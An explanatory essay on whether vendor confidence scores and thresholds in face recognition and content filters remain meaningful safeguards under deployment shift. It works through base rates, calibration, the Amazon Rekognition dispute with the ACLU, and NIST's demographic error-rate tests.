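# Do Vendor Confidence Scores Remain Meaningful Safeguards Under Deployment Shift?

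## What a confidence threshold promises

A confidence score is a number that an AI system attaches to an output, meant to indicate how reliable the output is. Face recognition software produces one for every pair of faces it compares. Content filters produce one for each kind of harmful material they look for, and a language model can produce one for an answer. The vendor is the company that builds and sells the system and supplies the scores. The deployer, which might be a police force, a bank or a website, runs the system on real people or requests and decides how to use the scores, usually by setting a threshold. A threshold is the score at which an output triggers an action, such as an alert to an officer, a blocked message or a referral to a human reviewer.

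Thresholds appeal to deployers as safeguards because they are easy to set and look exact. A deployer that wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold. But someone chose that threshold based on how the system performed on one set of test data, and the deployer applies it to other people, cameras or questions. Any difference between the test data and the data in deployment counts as deployment shift. Whether a threshold keeps its meaning under such a shift depends first on what it meant on the test data, which is often less than users assume.

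### From an input to a decision

Face recognition products mostly follow the same steps. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a service card from Amazon's cloud division, describes them for one widely sold product. The software finds the face in an image, crops it and turns it upright. It converts the crop into a face vector, a list of numbers that represents the face. It then compares two such vectors and returns a similarity score, which on Amazon's scale runs from 0 to 100. The designers aim for high scores when two images show the same person and low scores otherwise, whatever the lighting, pose or expression. The customer, not the software, decides whether the two people are the same, using a threshold, human judgment or both.

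Some uses compare only two images, such as a selfie and a passport photo. Others are searches, in which the software compares one face image (the probe) with every face in a stored set (the gallery, or watchlist in live use). A search without a threshold returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however poor the resemblance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, notes in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that when the person in the probe is absent from the gallery, every candidate is wrong and a human investigator has to clear them all. A threshold lets the system return no candidates when no face in the gallery is similar enough.

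A classifier sorts inputs into categories and scores each category. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's content filter, shows the output for a still from a war film. On a scale from 0 to 1, the filter scores the image 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and flags it only for violence. The two scores add up to more than 1, so they cannot be shares of a single total. Many other classifiers make their scores sum to 1 across the possible categories, pick the category with the largest score and report that score as the confidence.

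### Three readings of "99 percent"

A figure like 99 percent can be a position on the vendor's scale, a success rate on a test, or the chance that a particular output is right. A police officer or a moderator wants to know the last of these.

A confidence score can be interpreted only on the scale of the algorithm that produced it. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist, lists the scores that four algorithms gave a pair of John Lennon photographs taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave 6803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118, both strong matches. Two algorithms from 2014 gave 2521 and 0.562, and both failed to match the photographs. A score of 0.562 from one vendor can therefore be much weaker evidence of a match than 0.4118 from another. Grother's table makes the four scores comparable by also listing how often pairs of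 different people reach each one. That rate is below 1 in 2 million for the two strong matches, 1 in 500 for the 0.562, and nearly half for the 2521.

NIST states that similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities of match, or non-match". Developers choose their own ranges (0 to 1, 0 to 100, 300 to 10,000), so a threshold value depends on the developer, the algorithm and often the version of the algorithm. Readers are more likely to mistake a score for a percentage probability when the scale ends at 100 than when it ends at 10,000.

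AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* calls a similarity score "a statistical measure of how likely" two faces are to belong to the same person, but cautions that even 99 percent similarity does not guarantee a match. A higher score does make a match more likely, but the score can't in general be read as the probability of a match. According to Amazon's own service card, the software works only from the two images. The probability that they show the same person also depends on other facts, above all whether the person was likely to be in the gallery to begin with. The same score therefore can't equal the right probability both for a traveler at a boarding gate and for a stranger walking past a stadium camera.

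A confidence threshold also differs from test accuracy. The service card describes a test in which iBeta, an accredited laboratory, set the threshold at 95 and ran the software on sharp, well-lit identity photos from six groups divided by skin tone and gender. In the worst group, 99.99988 percent of the pairs of different people scored below the threshold, so roughly 1.2 pairs in a million produced a false match. Accuracy at a threshold of 95 was therefore far above 95 percent in this test, but it could be lower on worse photographs.

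The same confusion has also occurred in police work. Robert Dillon, a Florida man, spent a night in jail in 2024 after a facial recognition search flagged him as a "93% match" for someone who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant 300 miles from Dillon's home, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). The score measured how similar two templates, NIST's term for face vectors, were. The probe images were grainy surveillance stills, as the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents him, recounts in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), and a restaurant employee had also picked him out of a photo lineup. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

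A casino case in Reno shows more directly how such a score can affect an officer's reasoning. The *Complaint* that opened Jason Killinger's lawsuit (Keyser-Cooper, 2025) alleges that casino security told the officer their software had found a "100 percent match" between Killinger and a man they had barred. Killinger had a valid driver's license in his own name, and his eye color, height and weight differed from the barred man's. According to the complaint's account of the body camera recording, the officer cited the 100 percent match and guessed that a contact at the licensing office had supplied Killinger with false papers. Fingerprints at the jail established his identity. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the quoted words come from the recording, and they suggest that the officer treated the score as firmer evidence than the documents that contradicted it.

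Classifier scores are also easy to mistake for probabilities. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a post on a developers' forum, quotes earlier OpenAI documentation that warned against reading the filter's scores that way. The current guide describes the scores as the model's confidence.

### The error rates behind a threshold

If the score has no fixed meaning, it has to get its meaning from the error rates that testers measure at a given threshold. Three of these rates are common in face recognition.

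The false match rate (FMR) applies to single comparisons between two photos. To measure it, testers compare many pairs of photos of different people and calculate the share that score at or above the threshold. NIST recommends using pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity, which is a harder test than using random pairs.

To measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR), testers search a gallery for people who are not in it and calculate the share of searches that still return anyone at or above the threshold. To measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR), or hit rate, they search for people who are in the gallery and calculate the share of searches that return the right person at or above the threshold. NIST usually reports the complement of the hit rate, the miss rate.

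Raising the threshold lowers both FPIR and TPIR, so every threshold is a compromise between false alarms and misses. NIST notes that operators usually aim for a particular FPIR. The target may reflect a security policy or the number of candidates that human reviewers can check.

With a well-chosen threshold, no more than 2 in 1,000 people who are absent from the gallery should set off an alert, provided the searches resemble the test searches. This limit is useful, but it covers only people who are absent, so it doesn't determine what share of the alerts will be correct.

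### Base rates

To get from error rates to the share of correct alerts, one more number is necessary: the base rate, meaning how common the thing being looked for is among the cases the system sees. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a flagged case is a true positive:

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

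Take a detector with a hit rate of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, and run it on 100,000 cases.

| Positives among 100,000 cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (1 in 2) | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 99 | 999 | 9% |

Every row uses the same detector and threshold. A vendor who tests on a balanced set, half positives and half negatives, can truthfully report that 99 percent of flags were correct. A deployer whose data contains one positive in a hundred will find that half of the flags are wrong. For 99 percent of flags to be correct at one positive in a thousand, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 without the detector missing any more positives.

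Real uses of face recognition fall at both ends of this range. In NIST's examples, passengers at a boarding gate are almost always in the gallery, while a watchlist camera at a football stadium may scan tens of thousands of people a day, almost none of whom are in the gallery. At the stadium, even a small FPIR applies to a very large number of bystanders.

### Calibration

Some systems do aim to output probabilities, and the standard for them is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches observed frequency. A calibrated model is right on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) formally defines a model as calibrated if, for every *c* from 0 to 1, the proportion of correct predictions among those with confidence *c* is *c*.

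Real models miss this by some amount, and researchers most often report the amount as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence. Within each bin they compare the share of correct predictions with the average confidence, and then they average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of predictions in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

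Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence.

Pavlovic calculates the ECE for nine predictions by a model that labels pictures as cat, dog or toad, using five bins of equal width. Two predictions fall between 0.4 and 0.6, with an average confidence of 0.545 and one correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.045. Four fall between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.6875 and three correct, a gap of 0.0625. Three lie above 0.8, with an average of 0.867 and two correct, a gap of 0.2. Weighting the gaps by each bin's share of the predictions (2/9, 4/9 and 3/9) and adding them gives an ECE of about 0.104.

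The largest gap is in the most confident bin, whose predictions a high threshold lets through, and an average can hide it. For risk-averse applications, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests looking at the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin and is 0.2 in this example. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.18 (counting a value on a boundary in the lower bin).

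A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, either. Pavlovic imagines a data set of ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" with 70 percent confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, yet no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score. If the same model is given a data set in which only two of ten pictures are cats, its answers and confidence stay the same, but its ECE rises to 0.5. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model, so the ECE a vendor reports describes the model's calibration on the vendor's data.

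Neural networks tend to report too much confidence, which is the dangerous kind of error. *V-ECE* (2026) traces current interest in calibration to a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that deep networks are systematically over-confident, a fault that later designs have only partly corrected. Recalibration can reduce the error by using fresh labeled data to fit a new mapping from scores to probabilities or to choose a new threshold.

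### What can change between test and use

A confidence threshold can fail when the base rate, population, input quality, gallery size or model version changes. These shifts cause failures at different points.

When the base rate changes, the hit rate and the false positive rate stay the same, but the share of flags that are correct changes, as in the table above.

Error rates can change when the population does. NIST observes that deployers often use a threshold supplied by the developer or supplier, who often set it in internal trials that may have had a different demographic mix. If the system produces more false positives for some group, and the deployer both enrolls and searches for members of that group, there will be more false alarms than forecast. The system normally cannot correct for this by itself because it applies the same threshold to every probe.

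Input quality affects error rates even when the population stays the same. AWS compares two hypothetical identity checks that both start from a passport-style photo. One then uses phone selfies, and the other uses blurrier, darker images from a doorway camera. AWS expects different error rates from the two even if both customers deploy the software perfectly. Poor images cause missed matches, but Grother shows that very low-resolution faces can also produce high scores for images of different people.

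A larger gallery gives each search more chances to hit on a lookalike, so in many systems FPIR rises even though the FMR stays the same. NIST explains that some developers adjust each score based on the other scores in the same search, so the same two photographs can receive different scores in different galleries.

A new model version can change what a given score means, even if the deployer changes nothing. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its filter and warns that policies that rely on the category scores may need recalibration. Innovatrics, a biometrics vendor, is unusually explicit about which versions of its fingerprint software its figures cover. For versions up to 1.58, it pairs a threshold of 9500 with a false match rate of 1 percent, and 13700 with 0.01 percent. The company also notes that scores vary with the scanner and with how people place their fingers.

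### How much a clean test proves

A deployer worried about these shifts can run trials under local conditions and count the errors. A small set of trials often produces no errors, but that is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate consistent with zero errors at the 95 percent level. Unless *n* is very small, that rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero errors in 100 searches are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, and zero errors in 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1 percent. To support an FMR of one in a million, a tester would need about three million comparisons with no false matches.

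Independent comparisons are hard to get at that scale. A thousand volunteers yield 499,500 pairs, but each face appears in 999 of them, and one person who resembles many others can account for a large share of the errors. These pairs therefore carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and the true bound is looser than 3/*n*. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trial. Three thousand error-free searches of a small gallery, with good photographs and last year's software, do not limit the error rate for a larger gallery, worse photographs or newer software.

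## Amazon Rekognition and the 80 and 99 percent settings

The first big public argument over whether a vendor's threshold works as a safeguard began in July 2018. It concerned two thresholds on Amazon Rekognition's scale from 0 to 100, the default of 80 and the 99 that Amazon said police should use.

### The ACLU's search of Congress

In a test that cost $12.33, the ACLU built a gallery from 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for all 535 members of Congress, using public photos of them and Amazon's default match settings. Snow (2018), an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, reported in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software matched 28 members with someone else's arrest photo.

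Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech* misreports this figure as a 39 percent error rate among non-white members, but it is their share of the errors. People of color probably accounted for 11 of the 28 false matches and about 107 of the 535 members. On those counts, roughly 10 percent of members of color were falsely matched, compared with 4 percent of white members. If color had made no difference, a split this uneven would have occurred in only one or two of a hundred such tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, 28 errors are too few to measure the gap precisely.

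### Amazon's reply

Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a spokesperson who called 80 percent acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but not for identifying people. The spokesperson said the company guided customers to "at least 95% or higher" for police work.

Matt Wood, who ran machine learning at Amazon's cloud division, gave a different number in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018). He told police not to go below 99 percent and to treat even those matches as one input among others. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later compiled a timeline of Amazon's advice in *About-Face*, which dates the 95 and 99 percent recommendations to the same day.

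Wood's best evidence was that Amazon searched for the 535 members again, with the threshold at 99 and a larger gallery of 850,000 faces, and misidentified nobody, according to the passages of his post that the CCTV User Group quotes. The larger gallery makes this result more impressive. The ACLU's 28 false matches came from about 13.4 million comparisons, or roughly 2 per million. At that rate, searching 850,000 faces at a threshold of 80 would return between one and two wrong people on average for each member, and most members would have had a false match.

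Amazon had other reasonable points. A default has to serve customers who sort family photos, and they may mind a missed face more than a wrong match. A test of how a product performs in police work should use the setting police are supposed to use. The ACLU also counted the software's raw output, whereas Wood said that police used Rekognition almost exclusively to narrow the field for human reviewers.

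Wood's argument that a gallery of mug shots might have skewed the ACLU's results was weaker. Police also search mug shots, so if such galleries produce more false matches, police customers get more of them too. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* noted that Wood offered no assurance about how Amazon kept its customers from making the same mistake.

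### What the two tests measured

Assuming that no member of Congress was in either gallery, both tests measured the false positive identification rate (FPIR). The ACLU got 5.2 percent at a threshold of 80 percent, and Amazon got zero at 99 percent. These results are consistent, since raising a threshold is supposed to reduce false positives. But Amazon also changed the gallery, so its rerun doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

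Neither test measured the hit rate, because none of the searches had a correct match in the database. Software that never returned a match would also have produced Amazon's result of zero false matches. Judging 99 percent as a police setting requires knowing how many wanted people it misses, particularly when the probe image is a grainy surveillance still rather than a politician's portrait.

Zero errors among 535 people is also limited evidence, because by the 3/*n* rule it is consistent with a true FPIR of up to about 0.56 percent, or 1 search in 180. At that rate, a police force that ran 1,000 searches a year for people absent from its gallery could get five or six false leads, and a camera that scanned 10,000 passers-by a day could produce more than 50 false alerts a day. For the roughly 107 members of color, the upper bound is about 2.8 percent. The roughly 455 million comparisons in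 Amazon's rerun are far from independent, because they all used the same 535 people as probes.

Neither side published error rates by group at 99, or results on poor images. Amazon also did not publish the data behind its recommendation, such as the false matches and misses it had measured at 95, 97 and 99. Without those figures, a police force that heard 95 from the spokesperson and 99 from Wood could not tell how the higher setting would change its false matches and misses.

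NIST's public tests could have supplied some of this, but Amazon had declined to enter Rekognition. The company said the test examined an isolated algorithm and wouldn't work on its cloud-based search. A NIST official replied that other companies with similar products had managed it, according to a *Washington Post* story reprinted in the Daily Herald as *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*. When the story ran in spring 2019, Amazon said it was redesigning parts of the system so that Rekognition could be tested.

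### A sheriff's office that used no threshold

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon was the first police agency known to use Rekognition. Adzima (2017), the analyst who built its system, described the work in *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement*, a guest post on Amazon's blog. He loaded 300,000 mug shots into a gallery. His code for the web version requested up to five faces and set no threshold, while his code for the mobile version set the threshold to 0.85. POGO reads this as 85 percent, but Amazon's scale runs to 100, so if the software applied 0.85 on that scale, it would have filtered out almost nothing.

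Adzima's office tested the tool on 20 photos of people whose identities only a detective knew. Staff chose the face in the results that they thought matched best, and were right 75 percent of the time. With only 20 photos, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent. The test measured the software and the staff together, and Adzima reported no false positive rate.

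He also described a theft from a hardware store. A photo from the self-checkout camera returned four matches with more than 80 percent similarity, and one of the men looked familiar to the staff. A detective then found a Facebook photo of him in the same hoodie as the thief. Amazon had presented this lead, from a match at roughly 80 percent, as a success on its blog a year before it told the ACLU that 80 percent was wrong for police work.

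In early 2019 a reporter asked the office whether it followed the 99 percent guideline. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined* quotes the spokesperson's answer: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The *Post*'s reporters spent two days with the deputies that March and found that every search returned five faces, however low the scores, and that deputies never saw the scores because Adzima had removed them. He told the reporters that when a search returned no faces, deputies wondered whether they had done something wrong.

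This design was much looser than the one the ACLU had tested. A system that always returns five faces will return five wrong people whenever the person being searched for isn't in the gallery.

| | Gallery | Threshold | Searches for absent people that return someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU test | 25,000 | 80 | 28 of 535 |
| Amazon's rerun | 850,000 | 99 | 0 of 535 |
| Washington County | about 300,000 | none | all, by design |

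The office's spokesperson said that it had always regarded the results as leads, not matches, and that its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. A threshold of 99 would also have excluded a correct identification, with a score of 96.03, that appears on one of the office's own slides. For an investigator with time to check five faces, a longer list of candidates can be worth the extra errors.

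In that case the safeguard is the investigator, but the Oregon investigators saw five faces without their scores, so they could not tell whether the best match had scored 99 or 40. Marc Brown, a public defender, told the *Post* that a computer's suggestion could also lead officers to look for evidence to support it. The office trained its deputies with an emailed copy of its policy and a short slide presentation. One slide showed a search for O.J. Simpson that had returned a white man with a beard, as a warning that the results needed human interpretation.

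The Washington County office also let deputies search with artists' sketches, and its reviewers couldn't see the confidence scores for matches. Amazon told the *Post* that the sketch searches broke none of its rules, but that it expected human reviewers to "pay close attention to the confidence" of any matches.

### Who enforces the recommendation

Amazon did not require customers to use the 99 percent threshold. Its spokesperson told Gizmodo that a police customer who ignored the figure was not using Rekognition irresponsibly, and declined to say whether the company tracked its customers' thresholds. Amazon could have tracked them, because the threshold is part of the search request sent to its servers, as Adzima's mobile code shows. Amazon's documentation also allowed police to go below 99 percent when they wanted a larger set of candidates, for example in a search for a missing person.

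After Gizmodo's report, Wood defended the sheriff's office on Twitter, saying that humans reviewed every lead. According to POGO, another Amazon spokesman spoke approvingly of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Within weeks Amazon was again recommending 99 percent, in proposed rules for the whole industry. IT Pro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition* lists that threshold and human review among the proposals for law enforcement. Wood had already suggested in 2018 that government could specify the level for police. When the *Post*'s story ran, no federal law governed the use of face recognition.

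Amazon's current documentation still gives several thresholds. AWS recommends 99 on its page of facts about face recognition where highly accurate matches matter, such as in public safety, and accepts 80 for personal photo collections. Its service card offers 95 as an example for identity checks and 80 for finding people in photos and videos. Its sample code for searching faces in live video sets the threshold at 85.5, and a developer who copies the code gets that setting whether the cameras are in a shop or a police station.

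The service card's method for choosing a threshold is a better guide than any of these numbers. Amazon advises customers to collect pairs of images typical of their own use, label each pair as a match or a non-match, and try different thresholds until the errors are acceptable. It also suggests retesting periodically, because changes to the images or the service can affect the results. By that standard, a fixed recommendation of 99 percent needs more support than Amazon has given it. Amazon has kept the same number since 2018 while updating the software, and unless it adjusts the scale with each release, 99 is unlikely to have meant the same error rate throughout.

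The card gives no error rates at 99, only those from iBeta's test at 95. At that lower setting, even in the worst demographic group, the software missed fewer than 3 in 10,000 true matches and had a false match rate of about 1.2 in a million. That false match rate is negligible when comparing one selfie with one passport photo. But if it held across a gallery of 300,000 faces, about three in ten searches for people not in the gallery would return a false match. This calculation is pessimistic because it applies the worst group's rate to the entire gallery, but it also assumes much better photos than most surveillance cameras produce.

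In June 2020, Amazon replaced the recommendation for police departments with a moratorium on their use of Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations. The moratorium remains in the service terms that AWS updated in May 2026, with an exception for missing persons. Its scope is less clear. After the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies. Amazon answered that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation and that the service has many features unrelated to face comparison. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, a former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the technology to UK police despite the moratorium, and the company denies it.

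The same terms set conditions for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency takes any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must also train its staff and tell the public how it uses the technology. Amazon told shareholders in its 2022 proxy statement that it would suspend or terminate customers who broke its legal terms. An agency that kept its use of Rekognition secret would therefore risk losing access, but the law enforcement terms set no confidence threshold, so an agency can search at 80 percent without violating them.

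## NIST tests of one threshold across sexes, ages and regions

The dispute between Amazon and the ACLU lacked error rates for each group at one fixed threshold. NIST publishes these rates for the algorithms that developers submit to it. It has found that the same software at the same threshold can falsely match people in one group hundreds of times as often as people in another, even when all the photographs are good.

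### How the tests work

NIST runs separate tests for comparisons of two photographs and for searches of a gallery. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of tables last updated in March 2025, describes the test for pairs. For each algorithm, NIST finds the threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then measures the FMR at that threshold in 50 groups, one for each combination of two sexes, five age bands and five regions of birth. Both people in a pair come from the same group, and both photos are high-quality frontal portraits.

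Setting each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall FMR allows comparison despite the vendors' incompatible score scales. For each algorithm, the table gives the lowest and highest group FMRs and the ratio between them. It also compares women with men, people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35, and three regions with Eastern Europe.

The test for searches uses a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photos of 349,746 people. The probes are 858,098 better photos that staff took in application offices with a dedicated camera. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the FPIR for women born in Eastern Europe is 0.002, or 2 false alarms in 1,000 searches. It then applies that threshold to both sexes from Eastern Europe, East Asia, South Asia and West Africa. This table does not include age.

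NIST has no records of ethnicity, so it used country of birth as a proxy. For the searches, it chose countries with little recent migration between continents. The groups therefore correspond only loosely to, for example, the Black and Asian residents of an American city, whose ancestry is often more mixed.

### The 2019 study

NIST published the first large results in December 2019, in Interagency Report 8280. It tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, from four collections of photographs. According to NIST, a few earlier studies had looked at demographic effects in one-to-one matching, but none had done so for searches.

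NIST's main finding was that groups differed far more in false positives than in false negatives, which are failures to match two photos of the same person. False positive rates often varied across groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. In the application photos, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false positive rates and Eastern Europeans had the lowest. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. In US law enforcement photos, American Indians had the highest false positive rates.

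Women had more false positives than men, though sex mattered less than region or race. Rates were also higher among children and the elderly. NIST's *False match rates with matched demographics using application images* (2019), an annex to the main report, covers 195 billion comparisons among more than 880,000 good portraits. In those comparisons, women over 65 often had the highest false match rate of all.

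NIST's *Cross-race and sex false match rates in worldwide application images* (2019) also involved a deployment shift, because it set each threshold on pairs of mugshots, at an FMR of 0.00003, and then applied it to the application photos. A deployer does much the same when it takes a threshold from a vendor's trial and uses it on its own customers. The application photos were of higher quality than the mugshots, so anyone who equates deployment shift with worse images would have expected the threshold to hold up well.

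These figures describe software from 2019 and earlier. In 2022 NIST published a draft follow-up, Interagency Report 8429, much of which compares ways to summarize unequal error rates in a single number. Biometric Update reported at the time that the differences had shrunk but that the size of the improvement was hard to measure.

### Why one cut-off produces unequal errors

An algorithm gives most pairs of different people low scores, and the few scores that reach the threshold are false matches. NIST explains that the whole distribution of scores is higher for some groups. Two unrelated women from West Africa may therefore score higher than two unrelated men from Poland, and more of the women's scores then reach the same threshold.

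A modest shift in scores can have a large effect on the FMR because thresholds lie so far out in the tail. If scores from comparing different people follow a bell curve and the threshold lies four standard deviations above their average, the FMR is close to NIST's 0.00003. The table shows the effect of moving the curve upward while keeping the threshold fixed.

| Upward shift of the scores | FMR at the same threshold |
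|---|---|
| None | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 1 in 4,300 |
| 1 standard deviation | 1 in 740 |
| 1.8 standard deviations | 1 in 72 |

Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so the table only illustrates the mechanism. But it shows how a vendor could overlook the problem. After a shift of half a standard deviation, the groups' average scores look similar and their curves overlap by about 80 percent, even though the FMR has risen sevenfold.

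NIST attributes the displacement partly to training data with too few faces from some groups. It adds that developers have not trained their algorithms to equalize false positives. The Chinese exceptions fit the training data explanation if their developers trained on more East Asian faces.

Critics in *Tech Policy Press* have faulted NIST for testing on cleaner images than those in real deployments. NIST acknowledges that it does not have images with every kind of defect, but says that false positive rates differ between groups even on well-controlled portraits. Poor photos may widen or narrow those differences, depending on the algorithm.

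False negatives depend much more on photography. Weak lighting can underexpose dark skin, and strong lighting can overexpose fair skin. A camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or very short people captures their faces at an angle. A deployer can correct these faults with better lamps and cameras, but not differences in how the algorithm scores photos of two different people. In a 2022 talk, NIST described the differences in FMR as "massive even in cooperative images", meaning photos of people who face the camera willingly, and the differences in false negatives as small.

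### Comparisons of two photographs

The clearest current example is innovatrics_011, from the vendor Innovatrics. At the single threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, NIST reports these rates for pairs from the same group:

| Group | FMR |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

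The last rate is more than 200 times the first. A neighboring chart in the same slides gives a rate of 1 in 24,000 for the young Polish men, which would make the gap wider. That chart covers only men aged 20 to 35, so it isolates the effect of birthplace. Young men from Ghana had an FMR of about 1 in 1,550, roughly 15 times the chart's Polish rate. Birthplace alone therefore accounts for a good part of the gap, and sex and age multiply it.

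Even the Polish men's rate is higher than the overall 1 in 33,000, probably because the overall figure includes pairs who differ in sex, age or birthplace, and such pairs rarely match. A vendor's headline FMR may therefore understate the risk from impostors who share these traits with the person they impersonate, and someone using a stolen passport has good reason to choose one whose owner looks similar. A bank that relies on the 1 in 33,000 would underestimate the false match rate among older Nigerian women by a factor of about 460.

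Verihubs' *NIST Face Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), a guide by a company that sells identity checks, cites an even wider gap from Interagency Report 8429. It gives an FMR, at one threshold, of 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over, a factor of about 700. NIST's own slides for innovatrics_011 rank the groups in the same order but show a smaller gap. The direction of the difference is therefore well supported, but the factor of 700 rests on a vendor's summary and shouldn't be taken as typical of face recognition in general.

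Vendors differ in how high their error rates are for the worst-affected group. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* says the company had the lowest worst-case FMR in the world "by a substantial margin" in NIST's June 2023 test, but gives no figure for it. It does report a false negative rate below 0.65 percent in every group, but false negative rates vary less between groups than false match rates do.

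### From a pair to a gallery

Each comparison in a search is another chance of a false match. If one comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR, and the comparisons are independent, then all *N* comparisons in a gallery of *N* faces avoid one with probability (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one false match is the remainder:

$$\mathrm{FPIR} = 1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$$

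The FPIR is close to *N* × FMR when that product is much smaller than 1. A group with ten times the FMR then has about the same FPIR as other people would have in a gallery ten times as large.

| Faces in the gallery | FPIR at an FMR of 0.00003 | FPIR at an FMR of 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 95% |

Deployers usually raise the threshold as the gallery grows, to hold the FPIR steady. In NIST's example, a casino looks for 500 known cheats with software set to an FMR of one in a million. An innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. With 10,000 visitors a day, staff should expect about five false matches daily and would have to investigate each one. If the visitors and the cheats all came from a group with ten times the FMR, staff should expect about 50. NIST also cites a real case, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system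 produced thousands of false positives, according to the US Federal Trade Commission.

The formula does not hold for some products. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, which derives it, says that most search algorithms compare the probe with each gallery face in turn and sort the scores, but a significant minority work differently. Some stabilize the upper tail of the scores from comparing different people, which keeps the FPIR about constant as the gallery grows and also reduces the differences between groups. NIST links to results for a SenseTime algorithm whose FPIR grows with gallery size and an NEC algorithm whose FPIR does not. Other developers organize the gallery into a graph or an index.

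A tester can learn the FPIR of such products only by running searches. A deployer that plans to enlarge its gallery needs to know whether its algorithm keeps the FPIR constant.

### Who is in the gallery

The simple formula uses one FMR for everybody. With several groups, each person searched faces a different chance of a false match with each part of the gallery. Write $n_j$ for the number of faces from group *j* in the gallery, and $\mathrm{FMR}_{ij}$ for the rate at which people from group *i* falsely match people from group *j*. When these rates are low, the FPIR for group *i* is approximately

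$$\mathrm{FPIR}_i \approx \sum_j \mathrm{FMR}_{ij}\, n_j$$

NIST illustrates this with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match other women at a rate of 1 in 100,000, men falsely match other men at a rate of 1 in 10 million, and no one falsely matches a person of the other sex. The FPIR is then about 20 percent for women (18 percent by the exact formula) and 0.8 percent for men. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, it gets about 200 false positives for women and 8 for men, although women make up a fifth of the gallery.

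Real galleries behave somewhat like this one. In the search tests, a person was generally at least ten times less likely to falsely match someone from another group than someone from their own. A bystander's risk of a false match therefore depends mainly on how many people of the same sex and origin the deployer has enrolled. But males and females aged 12 to 20 also falsely match each other at significant rates.

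If a search works as a series of pair comparisons, the rates for innovatrics_011 imply that searching for a Nigerian woman over 65 in a gallery of 100 other women from that group would return a false match about three times in four. For a young Polish man searched against 100 other young Polish men, the figure would be about 0.6 percent. A real watchlist would need a far stricter threshold for such software. Even then, adding 100 people to the gallery would not raise false alarms equally for all passers-by.

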